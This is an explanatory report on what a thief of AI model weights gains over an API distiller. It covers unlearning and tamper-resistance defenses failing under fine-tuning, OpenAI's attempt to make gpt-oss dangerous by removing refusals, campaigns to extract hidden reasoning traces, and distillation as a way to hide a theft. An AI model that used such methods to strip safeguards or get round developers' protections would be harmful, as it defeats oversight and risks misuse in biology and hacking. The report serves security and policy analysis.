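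Filtering also seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering, and worse for a very narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxic language. The filtering applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, and the reasons are hard to check because developers publish few details. Hacking is particularly awkward to filter because attacking a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it. O'Brien's filter also removed many harmless documents, and a company that sells to biologists or security engineers would lose some of what those customers pay for.

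The decision to filter has to come early as well. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trained models of up to 521 million parameters and varied when filtering began. Filtering only toward the end of training was exponentially worse than filtering throughout. These models were tiny by commercial standards, but if the result holds for large ones, a developer that starts to worry about theft when its model is nearly finished will be too late to filter effectively. After refusal training on health questions, the model whose training data had been filtered most precisely refused them substantially more often than an unfiltered one, which eased the concern that a model ignorant of a subject might not recognize which questions to refuse.

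### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also leave the knowledge in and try to make the safeguards harder to remove. Many proposals for doing this begin with unlearning, which means training a model until it no longer produces answers on a chosen subject. The trouble is that a model can be silent on a subject and still be quick to learn it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, express this mathematically. Let S(θ) be a score for the forbidden ability of a model with weights θ, and let the attacker take one training step of size η in the direction that best fits the attacker's data, −g. The score then changes by approximately

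ΔS ≈ −η ⟨∇S(θ), g⟩

The angle brackets stand for multiplying the two sets of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum is large when the changes that fit the attacker's data also raise the forbidden ability. Unlearning makes S(θ) small when the model leaves the developer, but does nothing to make ΔS small.

Li and colleagues checked this on a model with 2 billion parameters, using facts it had never learned about a group of authors. They first applied several unlearning methods to suppress answers about those authors, then trained the model on the facts. A measure of how much of the material the model could reproduce rose from 0.112 to 0.326 with one method and from 0.032 to 0.257 with another. The methods slowed the learning somewhat but did not prevent it. The researchers propose making the parts of the network that would do the learning less responsive to such training,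 and report stronger resistance than with the older methods.

Casper and colleagues note that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but outside testers have found that the best methods withstand only several hundred training steps. Hossain and colleagues also tested such defenses as outsiders. The table shows two defended versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model next to the undefended one.

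| Version of the model | MMLU-Pro score before tampering | Highest harmfulness score after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | about 45% | 0.88 |
| CRL defense | about 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR defense | about 18% | 0.76 |

CRL barely affected the model's performance but gave it almost no protection. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score, but it also cut the model's exam score by more than half. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. No company could sell a flagship model with that much damage. Two other defenses did even more harm, reducing Llama models to 7–9% on the exam, roughly what guessing would earn. Those models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after malicious tampering.

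The defenses did better against a deliberately weakened attack. With careful tuning, one of them cut a Chinese model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such protection could stop a careless user from eroding the safeguards by accident, or deter someone with little time or skill. But a thief who has taken a flagship model's weights from a guarded data center is unlikely to give up after one weak attempt, and can keep trying on a private copy without interruption.

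## Further training and specialization

Besides removing refusals, a thief can use further training to make the stolen model better at a particular job, teach it new material, or turn it into a smaller model that costs less to run. A distiller can do all of this with the student model. The thief's advantage is starting from a stronger model, and its value depends on how much of that lead remains after both models have been trained further.

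### Ways to keep training a finished model

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. It trains the model on good answers, as distillation does, but the answers can come from anyone. It works well for adjusting tone and format, and for narrow tasks such as sorting insurance claims, where somebody can write or buy a few thousand good examples.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a grader instead of answers to imitate. Cursor, which sells a code editor, trained a programming model this way, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The model receives a codebase and a request and makes several attempts. Its reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered.

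Continued pretraining resumes training the model to predict the next token across a large body of text. It can add knowledge of, say, an obscure programming language or a company's archives, but it usually takes far more text and computing power than fine-tuning.

A trainer can let any of these methods change every weight, or can freeze the weights and train a small addition called a low-rank adapter. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers. Instead of changing a table W with m rows and n columns, the trainer learns two thin tables, B with r columns and A with r rows, and runs the model with

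W′ = W + BA

The thin tables together hold r(m + n) numbers, while W holds m × n. If W is 8,000 by 8,000 and r is 16, the adapter has 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% of W's 64 million. An adapter can't make every change that full training could, but it is often enough for a single task.

The thief can also distill the stolen model into a smaller one, as Google does with its own models. Unlike an outside distiller, the thief pays no API fees, has no account that can be banned, and can train on the full output distribution.

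### Three starting points

Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the closed model on them, and the fine-tuned model stays on the developer's servers.

| | Customer of a fine-tuning service | Distiller | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A closed model that the developer offers for tuning | The student | The closed original, perhaps before release |
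| Methods | Those the developer sells | Any | Any |
| Who can inspect the training data | The developer | Only the distiller | Only the thief |
| Result | Access to a tuned model | Weights | Weights |

For ordinary commercial work, a customer of the developer's fine-tuning service may have a better starting point than a distiller, because the service tunes the closed model itself. A company that wants the model to write in its house style has little reason to steal it. But the developer controls the service, so a customer who wanted to train the model on a weapons laboratory's records, or to run months of reinforcement learning on intrusions into power companies, would need the weights.

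Larger models cost more to train. A distiller can choose the student model's size, but a thief must work at the size the developer chose, at least until they have compressed or distilled the stolen model.

### Memory for a trillion parameters

Training a model takes several times more memory than running it. For each weight, the computer also stores a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Adam, a popular training algorithm, keeps two running averages of past gradients, and large training runs usually hold a second, more precise copy of the weights. *ZeRO* (2019), a Microsoft paper on training very large models, put the total at 16 bytes per parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that figure. The table below shows the arithmetic for a model with one trillion parameters. Its last column assumes that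 the adapters contain 1% as many numbers as the model.

| Held in memory | Bytes per trained parameter | Full training | Adapters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 2 TB | 2.02 TB |
| Gradients | 2 | 2 TB | 0.02 TB |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB | 0.04 TB |
| Adam's running averages | 8 | 8 TB | 0.08 TB |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB | 2.16 TB |

Full training would fill 200 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and adapter training would fill 27. Both also need memory for the intermediate results of processing text. In an example from *ZeRO*, the weights of a model with 1.5 billion parameters took up only 3 gigabytes, but the usual software of the time could not train it on a 32-gigabyte chip.

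Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and trainers can use less. Cursor used 8-bit and 4-bit number formats for parts of the calculation when it trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, but it still updated every parameter. It also needed separate machines to run the model's attempts at each task. A criminal group could probably rent enough hardware to train adapters, but full training at this scale requires the resources of a company or a state.

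### Leaked weights, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022, an intruder stole code and models from the company NovelAI, whose anime image generator was a specialized version of the open model Stable Diffusion. Hobbyists were running the leaked generator within days. Some merged it with other models derived from Stable Diffusion by averaging their weights, which can work when models share the same base model. Many users believed that several popular anime models released in the following months contained NovelAI's work.

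Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This did not require a leak, because the models' weights were already public.

Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. In mid-March, a Stanford group presented Alpaca, which it had made for less than $600 by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model. Others soon reproduced the result with adapters on a single consumer graphics card. Alpaca was distilled from the OpenAI model, but it needed LLaMA's weights as a base. Gudibande and colleagues studied imitations of this kind and concluded that better base models would help more than additional imitation data.

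A compressed copy of a model's weights can still be a useful starting point for training. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted "Miqu", a compressed model with 70 billion parameters. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an old Mistral model, which the company had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. Users expanded the compressed weights into a trainable format, fine-tuned them and merged them with other models derived from Llama 2.

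None of the three was a leading laboratory's best model. They were also easy to work with, because NovelAI's and Mistral's models were derived from public ones and Meta had published LLaMA's design and the code to run it. A thief with a closed flagship model might have to work out or rebuild much of the software around it.

### Products built on downloaded weights

Companies have since built commercial products by training downloaded weights further, with far more money than the hobbyists had. Cursor's Composer 2 is the best documented. Moonshot called Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 an authorized commercial partnership, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Cursor continued the model's pretraining on a large collection of text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Its report gives these scores, in percent:

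| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (start) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 (result) | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

After specialization, a model that had been well behind the closed leaders became competitive with them at programming. But the largest gain was on CursorBench, a test that Cursor built from its own engineers' work and ran in the same kind of environment it had used for training. Measured against Moonshot's own score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5, the gain on SWE-bench Multilingual would be almost zero.

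Composer 2.5, the next version, used the same starting weights. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and that 85% of the computing budget went into the additional training. If the other 15% was Moonshot's original training, Cursor used more than five times as much computing as Moonshot had. Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

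Cognition, a competitor of Cursor, used a similar approach for SWE-1.5, released in October 2025. It applied reinforcement learning to what it called a "leading open-source base model", which, as Willison noted, it declined to name. Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE 1.6*, report an improvement of more than 10% on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro from new training on the same pretrained model. *SWE-2 Models by Cognition* (2026), a page in the independent directory LLM Reference, names Kimi K3 as the base of the company's September model. If this is correct, and if Moonshot distilled Claude to make K3, as American agencies say, then an American company has legally specialized a model distilled from Claude.

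These products strengthen the case for distilling a model more than the case for stealing one. All of them started from models weaker than the leading closed ones, and heavy training in one field made up much of the difference. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's staff explained that a model's weights have a finite capacity, and that a company that needs only software engineering can devote all of that capacity to it. A distiller with a narrow goal may therefore need the original weights much less than one who wants a good general model.

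There is still good evidence that starting with a better model helps. In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards by the end of it. Cursor also tested possible starting models on questions about programming libraries. Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% correctly, compared with 88.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92.5% for GPT-5.4, so someone with GPT-5.4's weights could have started with more of that knowledge.

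Some early advantages fade, however. Cursor compared candidate models on their knowledge and on how well they kept track of edits to a file. It deliberately ignored tests of how well they worked as coding agents, because reinforcement learning can change those abilities drastically. This suggests that a thief's lead over a distiller would last longer in knowledge than in skills that both can train through reinforcement learning.

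Researchers also disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. Some argue that it mostly makes a model produce more reliably the solutions it could already find occasionally. If so, a student that never finds a solution can't learn it this way, and the stronger original has a lasting advantage. One test is to let the model make many attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the skeptics are right, training should raise the model's average score but not its score on this test. Training raised both scores for Composer 2. That is encouraging for a distiller, but it is one company's result in a field where the company had plenty of tasks and reliable grading.

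### What the weights leave out

The weights file doesn't include the training data, training code, reinforcement learning tasks and graders, or optimizer state that a developer also uses for training. The optimizer state is the extra information the Adam optimizer keeps during training. Researchers can infer some of a developer's methods from the weights, but they can't recover a library of graded tasks from them.

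The training tasks may be the most expensive thing that a thief of model weights doesn't get. Cursor trained Composer 2 on simulated versions of real programming sessions, each on its own virtual computer with a full set of developer's tools. It ran hundreds of thousands of these sessions at a time in a single cluster, and it kept a working copy of its product's servers so that the model trained with the tools customers would use. Someone who stole Composer 2's weights would get the skills this training produced but would have to build a similar system to extend them.

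Training code also contains many details that took effort to discover. Cursor found that, in one number format, a faster but slightly less accurate division method made training fail after roughly a hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Experienced engineers can find such problems again, but each one takes time and computing power.

The optimizer state matters less. A thief could use it to resume the developer's training exactly where it stopped, but people who download open-weight models rarely get it and still train them successfully, because the Adam optimizer can build up new averages during training. The optimizer state would also be six times the size of a 16-bit weights file, by the usual count of 12 bytes per parameter, which includes a higher-precision copy of the weights.

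Earlier versions of the weights could be more valuable than the finished model. Choudhury and colleagues say that to build SWE-1.6, Cognition went back to the pretrained model and redid all the later training to make the model more pleasant to use as well as more capable. Someone who steals only a finished model can't do this and has to train on top of whatever habits the developer gave it.

Stolen weights also don't include later versions of the model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that when American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models, a downloaded version keeps working but falls behind if no new ones follow. A thief who has lost access to the developer's network is in the same position, while a distiller can query each new release. Companies with enough resources may also stop needing another developer's model as a starting point. The Decoder's *Cursor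 announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor is training its next model from scratch, with 10 to 20 times the computing used for its earlier ones.

Neither stealing weights nor distilling a model provides the developer's data, code and graders, so their absence doesn't in itself favor distillation. But a distiller that is already an AI company has its own, built around a student model it knows well, while a criminal group with a stolen flagship model may have none. A rival laboratory could get the most from stolen weights because it has the staff and equipment to train them further.

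### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a skilled attacker could do with the downloaded weights by training private versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has technical skill, good equipment for reinforcement learning, access to expert data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not have built gpt-oss from scratch.

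Computing cost alone would not necessarily have stopped them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, that comes to about $4.2 million. The attacker in the study lacks both the computing and the expertise to build such a model.

OpenAI wanted to know whether this training could raise the model to "High", a danger level in its internal safety rules. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI compared the model with its closed model o3, which was below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

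The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA.

They then trained the model to use a web browser while working on biology questions, with some material from experts. The table compares the trained model with human experts and the other models.

| Test | Expert score | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
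|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | about 20%, exceeded | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| Practical knowledge rarely written down | 80%, not reached | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54%, not reached | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4%, not reached | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

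Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser. On the long questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Taking the most common of many answers to each question did not help further. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

For hacking, the researchers used 264 puzzles from security contests, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level contests for testing. On those, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, though within the margin of error, and three points lower than o3. Without hints, every model failed every task in five simulated networks.

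The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing hardly helped either, since 74% of the time the model did not try it. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on these skills. Other methods added no more than four points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical against a private copy of some software but would attract attention on a live network.

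OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, and the company published the weights. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it let outsiders examine the method. METR, which evaluates AI models, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent.

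The two documents differ on some details, but the differences don't affect the conclusion. The study puts the fine-tuned model a point above o3 on practical knowledge, while the model card puts o3 first. The study also reports some success in the simulated networks with hints, while the card reports none. This may be because the study used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one.

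Wallace and colleagues also list reasons a real attacker might do better. Their data sets were fairly small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and they did not try further pretraining on biology. They didn't give the competing open-weight models the same malicious training, so the study understates how dangerous those models could become.

### From gpt-oss to a stolen flagship

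The gpt-oss study provides little evidence of how dangerous a stolen flagship model would be, because it measured how much skilled people could increase the capabilities of a model that started below the danger level. In July 2025, the month before the study, OpenAI had already begun treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Someone who stole a model at that level would only have to remove its safeguards, not train it to be more capable.

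The best closed models have also become much better at hacking. In the test by UK AISI and CAISI, they got most of the way through a simulated attack on a company's network. gpt-oss failed in smaller simulated networks even after special training, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

The study is more useful as evidence about what further training adds. OpenAI used some of the best training methods available and got almost no improvement in hacking, while Cursor raised Kimi K2.5's score by 25 points on Cursor's own programming benchmark. Cursor had far more tasks to train on than OpenAI's few hundred puzzles, and it was training the model for an environment that Moonshot had not designed it for, whereas OpenAI had already trained its model heavily on related skills. A thief with limited data would probably get a result closer to OpenAI's, with most of a flagship model's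 value already present when it was stolen.

The thief might gain more from further training if the developer had deliberately limited the model's abilities, for example by removing dangerous material from the pretraining data. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss mildly, roughly halving several sets of biological data, but did not do this for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. When OpenAI tested both with refusals removed, they did about equally well in biology, so an attacker had little to restore. Further training could restore more in a flagship model with much stricter filtering.

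## Full output probabilities and hidden reasoning

A thief who uses a stolen model to train another one can use the whole reasoning trace and the probability of every token in the model's vocabulary, which often contains more than 100,000 tokens. API customers seldom get either.

### One sample or the whole distribution

Suppose the teacher is continuing the sentence "Tomorrow the weather will be" and only four tokens are possible. The teacher's probability for token i is p(i), and the student's is q(i). A distiller who has only the token y that the teacher wrote trains the student to reduce

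−log q(y)

A thief can use all the probabilities and reduce this sum instead:

−Σ p(i) log q(i)

| Next token | Teacher's probability p | Student's probability q | −log q | Samples needed to estimate p to within a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 17 |
| cloudy | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 75 |
| rainy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 225 |
| snowy | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 475 |

The distiller's loss depends on which word the teacher happens to write. It is 0.92 for "sunny" and 2.30 for "rainy". Over many samples, it averages 0.60 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 1.20 + 0.10 × 2.30 + 0.05 × 1.61, or about 1.16, which equals the thief's loss. Both kinds of training therefore push the student toward the same probabilities, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* also points out. Having the full distribution mainly reduces noise and the number of samples needed.

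The last column of the table shows how many samples the exact probabilities can save. With n samples, the standard error of an estimated probability is √(p(1 − p)/n). To estimate the 0.05 probability of "snowy" with a standard error of 0.01, the distiller needs 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or 475 samples. The teacher would have to continue the same unfinished sentence 475 times, and a 1,000-token answer has 1,000 positions to estimate this way. A thief gets the exact probability by running the model over the sentence once.

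Students don't need to know each probability that precisely, because training averages over millions of positions and much of the noise cancels out. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained students with 300 million parameters on web text, using a teacher ten times larger. A student that learned from the text alone reached a loss of 2.81 when predicting text, while students that learned from the teacher's full distribution reached 2.75. Students also reached 2.75 when they learned from samples of the teacher's distribution that included about 12 different tokens per position.

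The student that reached 2.81 learned from web text rather than text the teacher wrote, so an API distiller would get a different result. But the experiment supports the idea that probabilities mostly reduce the amount of text a student needs. With ten times as much training text, all three methods reached a loss of 2.48, and the students with a teacher kept only a small lead on other language tests, 46.2 to 45.0.

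An API could return a short list of the most likely tokens instead of the full distribution, but a student model trained as if all other tokens were impossible becomes overconfident. In the shorter experiment, training on only the 12 most likely tokens gave a loss of 2.87, worse than training without a teacher. Assigning the leftover probability to the token that actually came next fixed much of the problem. With that correction, training on a list of 20 tokens closed 73% of the gap between training on text alone and training on the full distribution.

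Even a thief would struggle to store every probability. Anshumann and colleagues calculate that storing them for a trillion tokens of text, using the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3, would take 128 petabytes. The thief would have to save a sample of the probabilities or recalculate them during training.

### Learning from unlikely answers

The paper that gave distillation its name, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), pointed out that the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers also contain information. An image recognizer may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than the chance that it is a carrot. A student trained on the full probabilities learns from these differences which things resemble each other.

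Very small probabilities have little effect on the loss, so the researchers enlarged them with a setting called temperature, T. A model first calculates a raw score, or logit, z(i) for each possible answer, then converts the scores to probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is normally 1. Raising it to 2 in the weather example changes the teacher's probabilities from 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 to about 0.43, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.12. The order stays the same, but the unlikely answers count for more. The student trains at the same temperature and uses 1 afterward.

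On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also trained on the larger one's softened probabilities, it made 74, closing 91% of the gap. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though it had learned about them only from the larger network's probabilities for images of other digits.

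No realistic number of samples would have given the student this information. In one of their examples, a handwritten 2 has a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3. Estimating that chance to within a fifth would take about 25 million samples. But a digit recognizer nearly always assigns almost all the probability to one digit, so a single sample contains little beyond the correct label. Text differs because several tokens are plausible at many positions, and a distiller can learn a lot from one sample at each of them.

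Training on text alone can bring a student model close to its teacher in mathematics, as it did for some of the models DeepSeek distilled from R1. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), these models came from plain fine-tuning on R1's written reasoning, so the note about token probabilities in Epoch AI's article was probably wrong.

### On-policy distillation

The teacher's probabilities are more valuable when the student generates the text. A student trained only on the teacher's answers can make an early mistake that the teacher never makes, and then have to continue from a position its training did not cover. This problem gets worse in long answers.

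On-policy distillation avoids this by training the student on its own attempts. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token the student chose. For a token y, the training signal is

log p(y) − log q(y)

If the student in the weather example writes "snowy", to which it assigns four times the probability that the teacher does, the signal is −1.39 and training makes that choice less likely. If it writes "sunny", the signal is +0.41 and training makes that choice more likely. On-policy distillation gives a signal for every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives one grade for a whole attempt.

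Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a service for training models, illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. A small student model treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. A much larger teacher model heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding tokens.

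The savings can be large. Thinking Machines Lab quotes these results from Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models, in which a model with 8 billion parameters first learned from a teacher's text and then received one of two kinds of further training:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Chip hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
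| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the chip time. It isn't a general way to avoid the compute that reinforcement learning needs, because someone must first train a teacher that is good at the task. A thief can skip that step because the developer has already trained the stolen model.

The comparison with ordinary distillation is more relevant to how a thief differs from an API customer. Thinking Machines Lab began with a student that scored 60% on AIME after training on 400,000 prompts with written answers. It estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts with ordinary distillation. On-policy distillation reached 70% with about 77,000 additional prompts, using 9 times less computing if the written answers already existed and 30 times less if a teacher had to write them.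 These savings depend on extrapolating the student's progress to 2 million prompts. The lab also calculated them using the computing needed for a teacher with 32 billion parameters, although the experiment used one with 8 billion.

On-policy distillation can also be effective with very few prompts. In another experiment, a student model made 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem and approximately matched its teacher's score on AIME.

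Stolen weights don't include the developer's graded tasks, but a thief could partly make up for this with the model's full output probabilities. The thief can use them to score a student model's attempts token by token, without a separate test of whether each attempt succeeded. The thief still needs suitable prompts, and this training only brings the student toward the stolen model's level.

Most of these savings don't require the full distribution. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the most common version uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote, as Thinking Machines Lab did. But according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek argues that these single-token estimates can be noisy enough to destabilize training, so it compares the full distributions.

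*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company does this. The company loads the teachers' weights as needed, saves the output of each teacher's last layer, and recalculates the probabilities from that output during training, because storing all the probabilities would take too much space. An API customer has neither the teacher's weights nor the output of its last layer.

### Which APIs return probabilities

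On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, and few sellers of leading closed models offer them. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a method for distillers without access to probabilities, says that API access to GPT-5 or Claude provides only the generated text. In 2024, OpenAI's API could return the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely candidates for each token GPT-4o wrote. Those might have helped with ordinary distillation, but the API did not score text a student had written.

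Thinking Machines Lab's service, Tinker, returns the probability of each token in any text a customer submits, but it runs open-weight models. Developers of closed models have another reason to withhold probabilities. Outsiders can use them to recover some of a model's parameters, which is a separate attack from distillation.

A distiller can partly imitate on-policy training using text alone. Besides asking the teacher to grade the student's answers, it can train another model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, then train the student to produce answers that this model classifies as the teacher's. *SODA* describes this approach, called generative adversarial distillation. The student still learns from its own answers, but the training signal comes from the newly trained model instead of the teacher's probabilities.

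### What the reasoning trace adds

A reasoning trace consists of ordinary output tokens, so anyone who runs the stolen weights can read and save it. OpenAI gives API users optional summaries instead.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested how much worse a student model performs when it trains only on final answers. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters answered 10,000 prompts, and a student half its size trained on the answers. The student scored 67.8% on a mathematics test when the answers included the working, but 31.4% when Jiang removed the working and left only results such as "42". Its programming scores did not fall, probably because the code itself shows how to solve the problem.

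This result overstates the effect of hiding a trace. Jiang had switched off the teacher's separate reasoning mode, so the experiment removed the explanation an API customer would normally see. The student could also already do mathematics, and training on answers alone may have taught it to stop showing its work.

OpenAI made a more realistic comparison in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trained copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy got what users see, including final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use, while another got the exact traces.

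Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that, after fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests than the student trained on summaries. But OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that, after additional training, the student trained on exact traces stayed ahead only when the students could use the largest amount of computing tested for answering. With less, the student trained on summaries did better. OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces can limit how much hacking ability a student gains. This seems reasonable, but the study also suggests that later training can erase much of the traces' advantage.

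### How well APIs hide the traces

In July 2026, Sokhansanj wrote that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full reasoning chains or token probabilities. The claim about reasoning was out of date by August, when researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and other organizations showed that they could recover hidden traces from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports that all three companies changed their APIs to fix the problem.

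Distillers had been trying to do the same. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the effort, but did not say how many attempts had succeeded. In a report also published in September, Anthropic said Moonshot had obtained full reasoning traces from Claude.

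In October, the security company Xint reported another leak. A flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens long conversations, had let Xint recover raw reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by then, and Xint did not report training a model on the traces, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

OpenAI says that in automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If outside attackers do no better, distillers will find it much harder to collect reasoning traces in bulk. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and its previous round of fixes had not removed the compaction flaw.

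Some distillers may not need leaked reasoning traces, because they can train a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from answers and summaries. In tests, student models improved more with these reconstructions than without them. The real traces can still contain steps that the reconstructions miss. A thief with the weights can generate real traces for any prompt, along with the probabilities for every token in them.

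### Why distill a stolen model?

A thief who already has the original model may still want to train another from it. The simplest reason is that a smaller model is cheaper to run. Hinton and colleagues developed distillation because the models that learned best were often too slow and expensive to serve to many users. Holding the weights of a trillion-parameter model takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while a student with 32 billion parameters fits on one. The thief might accept a weaker model to save that money, especially for a narrow job.

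A rival laboratory may also want to transfer the stolen model's abilities to its own model, which its software and equipment already support. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, explains that in on-policy distillation the teacher can have a different architecture from the student but must share its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Otherwise, the two models' probabilities may refer to different pieces of text.

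*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) says that the strongest teachers for web-browsing models usually don't provide their full probabilities or share a tokenizer with the student, which is an obstacle for API distillers. A thief who takes the tokenizer along with the weights can build a student that uses it. Researchers are also working on distillation between models with different tokenizers, the subject of *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026).

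A thief could use the stolen model as one of several teachers. Hugging Face reports that several leading developers now train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then use on-policy distillation to combine them in one model. Nvidia used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A laboratory with a similar system could try to gain the stolen model's programming skill, for instance, while keeping what its own model does better.

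A thief who retrains the stolen model could repair the side effects by distilling from an untouched copy. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of company documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the original model brought instruction-following back up to 83% and raised the score on company questions to 41%. Someone distilling through an API can do this with earlier versions of their student model, but a thief can use it to preserve the abilities of the stolen original.

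Distillation could also hide a theft. A company that sold access to a stolen model would be running the developer's weights, and anyone who obtained both copies could compare them. A student distilled from the stolen model has different weights and can have a different size and architecture. If its answers resembled the original's, the company could say the student had learned from outputs available through the API or posted online.

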